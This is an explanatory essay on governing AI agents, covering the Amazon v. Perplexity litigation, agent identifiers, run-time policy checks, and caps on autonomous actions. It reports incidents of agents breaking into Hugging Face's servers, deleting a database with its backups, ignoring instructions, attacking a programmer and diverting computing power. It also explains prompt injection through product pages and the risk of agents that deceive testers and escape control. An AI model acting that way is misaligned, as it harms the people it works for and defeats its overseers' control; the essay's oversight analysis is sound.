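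Much depends on whether the Assistant is more like a browser or a human assistant using the customer's password. Customers don't need Amazon's permission to use Chrome, so if the Assistant is a kind of browser, the customer's permission should be enough. If it is more like a human assistant, Amazon can bar it from the site.

### From the injunction to the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agents out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she extended the *Power Ventures* rule to AI agents, so a site could revoke an agent's access even if the user consented. McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, complained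 that Chesney, in a short opinion, never considered whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant.

Perplexity had asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, to compensate it if the injunction proved wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused because Perplexity had based the sum on its whole market value and she could not tell what losing access to Amazon accounts would cost it. She also declined to suspend the injunction during an appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that two appeal judges suspended it just before it was due to take effect on 17 March. The suspension left the merits for a later panel.

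At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Stockopedia quotes both judges.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not rule on authorisation.

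This conclusion depends on how Comet works. Suppose Marla asks it for batteries. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next step, such as clicking on the search box. Comet carries out the step, Amazon returns a new page, and the cycle repeats. Rijo reports that the judges drew on a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others said that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's.

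Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system or part of one. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is Marla who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The court treated *Power Ventures* as a case mostly about authorisation that did not settle who had accessed the computer.

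SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes the rest of the opinion. Courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, since the state law also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because shoppers who chose the Assistant would blame it, not Amazon, for a bad purchase, and Amazon had offered little proof of a security risk. An injunction would also "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

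Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the judges would have taken the security risk more seriously if the hearing had come after the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in probably should not have mattered much, because those agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Reports of attackers hijacking Comet itself are better evidence of what Comet might do.

### What the ruling leaves open

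Even if the Assistant is a tool, Perplexity could be the one using it to break into a computer. Perplexity's servers determined what the Assistant clicked, although Marla chose the batteries. The court gave more weight to Marla's direction and to the fact that her own machine made the connection.

A developer that ran the browser on its own servers and logged in as Marla would therefore be in a weaker position, even though the purchase and Amazon's objection would be the same. "Buy with Pro" worked more like this. ZwillGen points out that the court did not rule out that a developer could control its agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access.

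Courts have faced this problem with older software. Eric Goldman, a law professor, discusses a 2007 case in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. As Goldman understands the unclear facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for quickly buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG even though the brokers operated the software. Goldman expects courts to examine what each agent's provider does, with inconsistent results and high legal costs, because nobody yet knows what makes a provider liable.

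The ruling could also leave no one liable under the statute when an agent does something its user never wanted. The user whose agent cancelled other people's gym reservations might lack the intent that the statute requires, and the agent's developer might not have "accessed" anything. The members who lost their places might still be able to sue under another law, because the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

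In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". It can close the account of a customer who sends an agent, or sue them for breach of contract. Closing accounts would deter people, but Amazon would lose a customer each time, and suing someone over a small purchase would make no sense.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

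On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, and that it relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could matter because the appeals court limited its ruling to the facts before it. No decision on the new complaint had been reported by early December, so no injunction kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store, and no court had finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

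### How a shop recognises an agent

Amazon may lawfully try to block the Assistant, but first it has to tell the Assistant from Marla. With each request, a browser sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser. Amazon wanted Comet to use this line to show when the agent was active. In simplified form, the difference would be:

```
Marla browsing in Chrome:        Chrome/139.0
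Comet, as Amazon describes it:   Chrome/139.0
Comet with a declared agent:     Chrome/139.0 CometAgent/1.0
```

An engineer could write a rule in minutes to refuse every request containing "CometAgent". But the agent's own software adds that label, so the rule works only on agents whose makers label them honestly.

Facebook could block the internet addresses of Power's servers, at least until Power changed them. Amazon can't block Comet this way, because the requests come from Marla's own computer, with her usual address and login. This design helped Perplexity in court, and it also makes Comet harder to block.

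A site can still look for patterns in how a visitor clicks and scrolls. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta that Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. So a large company can recognise at least some undeclared agents, though it is unclear how many it misses or how often it blocks a human by mistake. A small shop is far less likely to keep up with a browser company that can release a new version overnight.

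### Who should be able to refuse

A legal right to refuse would be most useful to that small shop. It could tell an agent's developer to stay out and ask a court to enforce the request, without having to block the agent by technical means. The same right would help a booking site whose members keep losing their places, and nobody would have to predict what the next agent might do. According to Constantin, Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, much as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

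But Amazon also sells its own agents. Insurance Journal mentions Rufus, which recommends products and manages shopping carts, and "Buy For Me", which shops across other brands from within Amazon's app. An outside agent might tell Marla that another shop sells her phonograph for less, and it has no reason to spend time on advertisements. Amazon would therefore have a commercial motive to exclude even a perfectly safe agent. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. American courts seldom order a company to deal with a rival, so competition law may do little to stop this.

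Airlines and news publishers also want to control access, and their trade groups filed briefs in the appeal, as did trade groups for retailers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity because journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that volunteers lend them. If a platform could bring a hacking claim over access it had refused, it could stop an investigation of itself.

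A narrower right might let a site exclude an agent for what it does, such as overloading the servers or placing fraudulent orders, but not merely for being a competitor's agent. Somebody would then have to check the site's reasons, and a platform like Amazon could nearly always cite security. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a statutory right of access for agents.

Developers currently have a good reason to disguise their agents. Amazon asks agents to identify themselves but reserves the right to block them, so an honest developer may lose access that a dishonest one keeps. A better technical label would not remove that incentive unless shops also had a reason to admit labelled agents.

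## Identifiers that tie an agent to a responsible person

Comet could pass for Chrome because a browser writes its own user-agent string, and a shop cannot verify it. Several researchers and standards bodies want agents to carry a label that a service can check and that can be traced to the person or company responsible for the agent. A car's number plate similarly lets the police find the owner, though a passer-by cannot.

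### Systems outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose the broadest version of the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare training a model to behave well to teaching people to drive, and argue that agents also need shared systems outside the model, just as roads need traffic lights and speed cameras. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents and people, shape how agents interact with others, and detect and remedy harm.

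An agent identifier belongs to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and memory, because two copies of the same model may work for different people and behave differently. Identity binding then connects the identifier to a person or company, whose name can stay hidden until someone with authority needs it. Chan and colleagues accept that attackers could steal identifiers. A leaked record of an agent's activity could also help them choose whose agent to hijack.

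A service could open an agent channel, a separate entrance for agents, to shape their dealings with others. If a malicious message began spreading between agents, a shop could close the channel while people went on shopping. The channel is of little use if agents avoid it. In 2025 Chan and colleagues hoped that agents would choose such channels because they had difficulty with websites built for people, but warned that this might soon change. It largely has, since both Comet and Muse shopped on Amazon's ordinary pages. A shop would now have to attract agents in some other way, such as by allowing them more requests per minute.

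Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, are one way to remedy harm. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and a gym could restore bookings an agent had cancelled. But a rollback can't undo an injury caused by a robot, and merchants may resist a system that makes their sales less certain. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users careless, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging for them like insurance.

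Chan and colleagues also propose that people and agents report incidents. No company monitors an agent running on someone's home computer, but the people and agents it deals with could report it. However, investigators could do little with a report if nobody could identify the agent.

### A purchase with a signed identifier

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and other companies. It describes how existing security standards could provide such an identifier. Marla's phonograph can serve as the example.

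Before Orion does anything, an issuer gives it an identifier and a credential. The issuer could be an outside registry or the search company that operates Orion, and it may first inspect the software and the machine it runs on. The credential links the identifier to a public key. Orion's software holds the matching private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The credential expires after, say, an hour, and the software has to renew it.

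Orion finds the phonograph and Marla agrees to buy it. Orion then sends her to Yangtze's authorisation server, a computer that controls access to customers' accounts. She logs in there and approves the purchase, so Orion never handles her password. The server gives Orion an access token, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
agent:    search-company.example/orion/4821
user:     marla-7730
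service:  yangtze.example/purchases
allowed:  one purchase, at most $500
expires:  14:15 today
```

Orion's software attaches the token to the purchase request and signs the request with its private key. Yangtze's system then makes several checks, each of which would stop a different kind of abuse.

| Check | What it would stop |
|---|---|
| A trusted issuer signed the agent's credential | An agent that invents its own identifier |
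| The agent's signature matches the request | A thief with the token but no private key, or someone who changes the delivery address on the way |
| The token is for Yangtze | Reuse of a token meant for another shop |
| The purchase is within the limit | A $24 million book |
| Nothing has expired or been revoked | An agent whose issuer or user has withdrawn approval |

If Orion starts placing false orders, the issuer can refuse to renew its credential. That alone could take up to an hour to stop Orion, long enough for an agent that buys something every minute to place another 60 orders. Kasselman and colleagues therefore have services subscribe to security alerts, and require a service that receives one to stop accepting the agent's tokens without undue delay. Services also log which agent made each request, what it asked for, on whose behalf, and whether the request succeeded. With that log,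 Marla's bank could trace a disputed order to Orion and the search company.

The signature would have hindered the agents that attacked Hugging Face with credentials they found online, because a copied token is much less useful if it works only with a private key. Anyone who copies an ordinary API key can use it, often for a long time, and Kasselman and colleagues advise against such keys for agents.

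A valid signature does not show that Marla is getting what she wants. Orion could choose the phonograph that earns Orion's maker a commission. An attacker could also plant instructions in a product page that lead the model to request a different purchase, which Orion's software would then sign. Kasselman and colleagues keep the private key away from the model so that an attacker cannot extract it through the model, but the model can still request the wrong thing.

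### Number plates, expiry and agents without owners

Yangtze needs to know that someone is responsible for Orion, but it may not need to know who. The Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) reports that one question at a Harvard workshop in March 2026, which Zittrain helped organise, was whether agents should have "license plates" and how anonymous these should be.

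Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026, propose that the person or company behind an agent register with a third party, which would issue a pseudonymous identifier. The identifier would be "pairwise", which normally means that each service sees a different one, so two shops cannot combine their records of a customer's purchases. The registry would also hold a profile listing the agent's underlying model, the evaluations it has undergone, the person it acts for and what it is allowed to do. A shop selling batteries might ignore all this, while a bank opening an account could demand much of it. A neutral party could hold the sensitive details and release them through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

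In 2024, Zittrain made a simpler proposal to label the traffic that agents send across the internet and to make agents expire. A label could help a network operator notice a sudden surge in traffic from agents, but it doesn't identify anyone unless it can also be traced to a registered person. The owner of a home computer controls the software that would add the label, and so could leave it off.

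Expiry is meant to stop an agent whose owner has paid for ten years of computing and forgotten about it. If the limit is in the agent's own code, anyone who can edit the code can remove it, as OpenClaw's owners can. A limit in the credential is more robust because services stop accepting the agent once the credential expires, even if the agent keeps running. But in Kasselman and colleagues' proposal, software renews credentials automatically, so a forgotten agent would renew its own for as long as the issuer allowed. To stop forgotten agents, as Zittrain wants, the issuer would have to periodically ask a person whether the agent should continue.

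Ball goes furthest in his essay *On the Loose*, where he says that agents should keep one identifier for life, as Americans keep a Social Security number, and that human users will need unique identifiers too. In a purchase like Marla's, every party should be able to see that the agent belongs to her. Ownerless agents would have their own identifiers, so that services could blacklist agents that commit crimes and freeze their assets. He would also bar ownerless agents by default from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

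Hadfield and colleagues' design requires each identifier to lead to a legal person, so an ownerless agent could not register. If services required that identifier, the effect would be close to the ban that Ball opposes. A weakness of his alternative is that a blacklisted agent could start a fresh copy and register it under a new number. Unless registration required a payment, such as a deposit, losing an identifier would matter little to an agent that earned barely enough to pay for its computing.

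Ball considers attaching the identifier to the model instead, so that crimes by one copy could lead services to blacklist every ownerless copy of the same model. An agent would then gain nothing by registering again as a new copy. He thinks this would also give agents that do AI research a reason to align their successors well. But if ten copies out of a million committed fraud, the other 999,990 would lose their income for something they had not done. Ball says the threshold for blacklisting would probably have to be much higher than one crime. A service would also need proof of which model an agent was running, and an owner who had altered an open-weight model could lie about it.

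Copying agents complicates all these designs. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can record an agent's ancestry when someone clones it, splits it into versions or merges it with another. The system should also work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They do not explain how a registry would do this.

### Standards in late 2026

Some parts of this system are already widely used, mostly those that depend on cooperation. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main programming kits when they released a new version in July. In that version, every request includes the name of the software that sent it, but the software supplies that name itself, much as a browser does.

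The protocol's authorisation rules are stronger, and use the same family of standards as Marla's purchase. The July version moves towards identifying software by a web address where its maker publishes a description of it, so a service can at least see who controls the address. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes these rules optional, and WorkOS (2026), which sells login systems, confirms that they remain optional in the July version. The rules also do not cover tools that run on the user's machine, which get their credentials from the environment they run in.

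Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets agents from different makers find and message one another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file with details such as its name, skills and web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the provider's name and the signature are both optional, so an agent can follow the standard without revealing who runs it. Even when a card is signed, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes, the recipient still has to decide which signers to trust and what to do when a signer revokes a card.

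The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on bots that visit websites. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, calls for signatures that would let a site verify which company or product a bot belongs to. Amazon could then confirm that a visitor was Perplexity's agent, but not that it was shopping for Marla, because the charter excludes authenticating the user. It also excludes methods for detecting bots that do not take part. The group was due to submit its first standards for approval in April 2026. Another IETF group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version in September, an early step towards a standard.

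In the United States, NIST proposed a project to show companies how to identify and authorise agents with existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the project at first to agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, and the project was still at the planning stage in November. A hospital could use the results to keep track of its own agents, but the initial scope excludes problems like the one Hugging Face had in July with somebody else's agents.

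### Agents that do not register

Criminals have no reason to register their agents. A reader of AI Frontiers, the newsletter that published Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, objected that registries assume agents will present their credentials voluntarily. Supporters answer that services could make registration mandatory in practice by refusing agents without identifiers. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

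This answer is convincing for services that already require credentials from every customer, such as banks and cloud companies, because they can require a verified owner without determining whether the customer is a person or an agent.

Control is harder for a website that people can visit without logging in, because the site has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors, of whom 500 are people and 500 are agents, and 450 of the agents identify themselves. The site can handle those 450 as it likes. To find the other 50, it has to check the remaining 550 visitors, so it examines ten people for every agent it catches. If more of the agents identified themselves, it would examine even more people for each one it caught. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may face extra friction in proving that they are not agents.

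Honest developers also need a reason to label their agents, because a shop such as Amazon may refuse agents that are labelled. A shop that wants labels would do better to offer labelled agents a benefit, such as the faster access that Chan and colleagues suggest for agent channels.

A registered owner may also be a shell company that cannot pay damages, or someone who lent their name for a small fee. An identifier also doesn't determine who is liable. If Marla's agent hires a second agent, which uses a third company's tool, each party could still blame the others even with a perfect log of every step. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that in such chains "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* recording the user's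 consent and each handover from one agent to the next, which would at least show where an instruction changed.

### Anonymity and the power of issuers

If every agent can be traced to a person, people who use agents lose some anonymity. Chan and colleagues mention whistleblowers and people whose safety depends on hiding their identity, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. Pairwise identifiers reduce the risk from shops, but the registry still records who is behind each agent, and a thief or a government might obtain those records.

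Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let a site tell wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the number of requests without tying any request to a particular sender. This would suit a news site that only wants to keep agents from overloading its servers, but it would not help someone who needed to sue an agent's owner.

Ball wants to keep anonymous speech, including anonymous social media accounts, and suggests a platform could verify that a human created an account without learning who. This exception covers Zittrain's curse, the agent that makes someone miserable wherever their name appears online, and the agent that attacked a programmer by name after he rejected its code. Their victims would know that a person was responsible but not which one. If a neutral party held the name and released it only on a court order, a victim could learn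 it, but so could a company trying to expose a critic. Judges would then have to tell the two apart, as they already do when someone asks an internet provider to name a customer.

Whoever issues identifiers can also decide who does business online. If most shops accepted identifiers from only two registries, a new developer could not sell a shopping agent until one of them agreed to register it. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company might refuse to recognise its competitors' identifiers. Amazon would have an obvious motive to do this because it has its own shopping agents.

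An issuer may also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A bad system can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide, because other networks accepted its false routing information without checking it. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version of the routing system that lets them verify this information.

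Having many issuers is one way to limit the power of each. Tech New Zealand's *Why AI agents need trusted identity infrastructure* reports that the Linux Foundation announced plans in June for an Agent Name Service built on the internet's existing domain name system. No single company could then easily shut out a competitor. But almost anyone can buy a domain name for a few dollars, often under a false name, so a domain alone is weak evidence of who is responsible. The service would also support the identifiers that companies use in financial markets, which are much better evidence but are not available to a hobbyist with one agent.

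Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start with existing standards, without a new law or public body. The AI AGENT Act, by contrast, provides for a registry at the Federal Trade Commission. Ball expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He thinks a start-up or non-profit that does not yet exist might have to build the system, with government as a partner.

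## Limits on what an agent may do and for how long

A service can use an identifier to find out who is responsible for an agent, but an agent with a valid identifier can still delete a database or email a customer's records to a stranger. Several researchers therefore propose run-time limits, which are rules that software applies before each of the agent's actions takes effect.

The difficulty is that an agent can act in so many ways. Suppose an agent has 50 tools and takes 20 steps, with a free choice of tool at each step. The number of possible sequences is:

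```
50 × 50 × ... × 50 (20 times) = 50^20 ≈ 10^34
```

An agent can make tool calls in too many different sequences for anyone to list the forbidden ones. A computer that examined a billion sequences a second would need about 300 million billion years to check them all, even ignoring the details the agent fills in for each tool. But a rule can describe a property that harmful sequences share, such as an email leaving the company after the agent has read a customer's file. To apply that rule, the software only has to record whether the agent has read such a file, however many steps the agent takes.

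### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, work this idea out formally under the subtitle "Policies on Paths". All three belong to Kyvvu, a company that develops software of this kind. They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

```
policy(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

A is the agent, along with facts such as its owner and registered purpose. P is the path, a record of every step so far with its input and output, and s* is the action the model has just requested. Σ is a record that covers all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that carrying out the action would break the policy.

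Suppose a company's support agent may read customer files and may also email people outside the company. It needs both permissions for its work, but together they could let customer data out. A rule against this gives only two values:

```
1   if s* is an outside email and P includes reading a customer file
0   otherwise
```

| Step | Requested action | Customer file already read? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
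| 1 | Email a courier | No | Allowed |
| 2 | Read a customer file | No | Allowed |
| 3 | Email a colleague | Yes | Allowed |
| 4 | Email the same courier | Yes | Blocked |

Steps 1 and 4 can be identical requests, so a rule that ignores the path must allow both or block both. Ordinary access control has this limitation because it depends only on the agent and the type of action. A filter that scans the email would catch a social security number but could miss a confidential detail that the agent had paraphrased.

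An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a policy in this sense, because nothing stops the action if the model fails to follow the instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did.

Some rules also need Σ. Suppose a bank keeps its advisers apart from its traders, and each side has an agent. If the advisers' agent reads about a secret merger and then hands a task to the traders' agent, neither agent has exceeded its own permissions. Only a record of both agents' steps would show that information about the merger may have reached the traders.

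The email at step 4 might only say when to collect a parcel, and a rule that blocked every such message would soon annoy people. Kaptein and colleagues therefore include a third option besides allowing the action or ending the task, which is to make the agent wait for a person's approval. They warn against requiring approval for everything. If 200 agents each asked for approval 30 times a day, reviewers who spent a minute on each request would need 100 hours a day. If agents asked only after reading customer data, and that applied to one request in twenty, reviewers would need five hours. Human oversight, which the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, is more likely to be meaningful in the second case.

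Policies can also give scores between 0 and 1. One example scores an outside email by the most sensitive data the agent has touched, so an agent that has read data at level 3 of 4 gets 0.75. The software then combines the scores of all policies:

```
combined score = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)
```

With 20 policies that each score an action at 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, which might block an action that no single policy would. The formula is correct only if the risks are independent. If all 20 policies respond to the same customer file, it counts one suspicion 20 times. No one yet has the data to show that a score of 0.7 means a violation in 70% of cases. Kyvvu's own software treats the scores as a measure of seriousness, not as probabilities.

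These problems matter less if most useful policies are yes-or-no rules like the one about email, as Kaptein and colleagues expect. Such a rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so an auditor can reproduce each decision from the log. The paper is conceptual, though, and reports no experiments on how often such rules prevent harm or obstruct useful work.

The rules apply only to actions that pass through the checking software, which is harder to ensure when an agent writes and runs its own programs. The paper suggests running such programs in a sandbox that reports each operation as a separate step, but describes complete coverage as an unsolved problem.

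### Evidence before an irreversible action

An agent's path contains only what the agent has done and what its tools have returned. It might not show whether a doctor's licence is still valid or whether new software has passed its tests. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring an agent to obtain proof of such facts from independent sources before it does anything irreversible.

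The proposal is modelled on how institutions already treat powerful people. A pharmacy requires a valid prescription from a licensed prescriber before it supplies a controlled drug, but it does not examine the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, the agent could make any plan, but only a separate program, the hub, would have the power to carry out certain actions.

Suppose an agent has written a new feature for a bank's website and wants to put it into use. It tells the hub what it intends to do, and the hub replies with a one-time number and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent takes the number to three services, which run the tests, record the code reviews and scan for security flaws. Each service signs its answer with its own private key, and the signature covers the one-time number and an expiry time. The agent can carry the answers back to the hub but cannot forge them, and it cannot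 reuse them for a different release. The hub then applies a fixed rule:

```
automated tests            all passed
code covered by tests      at least 80%
approvals from reviewers   at least 2
unresolved comments        0
serious security flaws     0
```

The hub refuses if any condition fails or any answer is missing. Otherwise, it releases the feature or gives the agent a permit for that one action. It also records the evidence in a log that reveals later changes, so an outside investigator could repeat the decision.

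This approach would have suited the case of the agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups in April. A hub could have required a signed statement from the backup service that a recent copy would survive the deletion. The agent could not have supplied one, and nobody would have had to foresee why it would try to delete the data.

Collecting evidence takes time, so the method is unsuitable for routine actions. But Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied to be irreversible. If that is typical, requiring evidence only for irreversible actions would delay fewer than one call in a hundred. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves each organisation to list its own irreversible actions.

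A signature also shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. If the testing service has poor tests, the hub will approve poor software. The hub also has no way to check why an agent requests an action, just as a pharmacy cannot tell whether a doctor wrote a formally correct prescription for an improper purpose. The method has only been built as a small working prototype so far, which is too little to judge how it would perform in a busy hospital.

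### A cap on unsupervised steps

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating how long an agent may act before a person has to step in. Osogami is concerned with the risks of human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, and argues that existing rules measure the wrong thing.

Those rules often depend on the amount of computing a developer used to train the model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, this gives:

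```
6 × 405 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 4 × 10^25
```

The figure is the same whether the model answers one question or runs an agent for a month. It also leaves out abilities that a model gains from extra computation during use, as when it reasons at length or tries many plans before choosing one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes the same criticism and adds that tools and memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent without further training.

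Osogami thinks that counting the computing an agent does during use would not solve the problem, because it is unclear where one run ends. An agent may store its results and use them in a later task, or pass them to another agent. Some agents may also retrain themselves on a plan that worked, so they can repeat it later with far less computing.

Actions are easier to count. Under the proposed rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. If experience had shown this for 99 actions, an agent could take 100 before it had to consult a person. The count could include only actions with outside effects, such as API calls, and not the model's internal reasoning. The developer or operator would give a regulator a list of the agent's permitted actions, the proposed cap, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

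The rule's weak point is the evidence of safety, because any test covers only a tiny sample of the possible action sequences. With 50 tools, there are already about 10^34 sequences of 20 actions. It would also take 75 years to raise the cap from 100 actions to 1,000 by adding one a month, and Kaptein and colleagues have already seen tasks that ran to thousands of steps. A regulator would probably raise the cap in larger jumps, but safe behaviour over 100 actions is weaker evidence of safety over 200 than over 101. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

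A cap on each agent's actions could also miss what agents do together. Hugging Face's log of the July attack contains about 17,000 events, an average of only about 24 for each of the 700 agents involved. The agents did plenty elsewhere that the log does not show, but a cap of 100 actions per agent on Hugging Face's servers might have stopped few of them. Osogami would count the linked actions of cooperating agents together, but this requires somebody to know that they are cooperating, and OpenAI did not know this until the July attack was over.

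The list of actions may be the part of the proposal with the largest immediate effect. Osogami writes that an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. A shop's agent with three tools would pass this test. The test would probably exclude agents with a terminal, whatever their cap, including OpenClaw and most coding agents.

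### Agents that nobody should build

Four researchers at Hugging Face wanted to stop developers from building the most autonomous agents at all, seventeen months before agents broke into their company's servers. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels by how much the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls |
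|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several prepared routes the program takes |
| Tool call | Which prepared function runs, and with what details |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

They reviewed the benefits and risks that companies and researchers attribute to agents, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. Greater autonomy also brings benefits, such as more help for less effort, but they found no clear benefit that requires the last level, at which an agent writes its own code. At the first four levels, developers determine which code an agent can use, so they can block a dangerous connection in advance. An agent that writes its own code can cause security failures that its developers did not foresee.

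They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports human control over decisions that could kill millions of people, but it is much weaker support for banning every agent that writes its own code, since most of what such agents do is easy to reverse.

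How much the ban would cover depends on which of the paper's definitions a legislator used. The table of autonomy levels classes any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include Claude Code and every other coding agent in common use. Elsewhere, the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent confined to a sandbox would be lawful, and the ban would amount to a duty to confine agents securely. The narrower ban is far easier to defend because it allows the useful work but still prohibits an agent with unrestricted access to its owner's computer.

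In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such agents may not exist yet, but they could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. An agent of this kind could have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because human interference might prevent it from reaching its goal. It might also behave well in a test and differently afterwards, so Cohen, Kolt and colleagues doubt that testing would uncover the danger. According to an abstract in the EBSCO database, they also propose mandatory reporting.

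If they are right about testing, Osogami's cap would be less reliable too, because good behaviour over 99 actions would be poor evidence about the hundredth. The cap would still limit how much an agent could do before a person checked its work. But their own proposal needs a way to tell which agents are "sufficiently capable", and Osogami points out that the only specific measure they suggest is the amount of computing used in training. A developer could stay under that threshold and still build a capable planner by using more computing when the agent runs.

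David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded the campaign group Evitable, wants to stop the development of advanced AI. In *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), he lists three incidents from a few weeks in early 2026: the published attack on a programmer, the deletion of Yue's email, and a Chinese agent's diversion of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. He argues that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe, and that more money is unlikely to change this soon. In a separate column, he says it will be hard to stop people from handing control to agents, so governments should agree on enforceable international limits on the capabilities of AI systems.

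Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* reports that he looks mainly to the governments of the United States and China to enforce these limits, and regards ending the production of advanced AI chips as the most robust method. Only a few factories can make such chips, so this would avoid having to supervise millions of agents. However, it would also prevent much harmless and useful AI, and the models people have already downloaded would keep running on existing machines.

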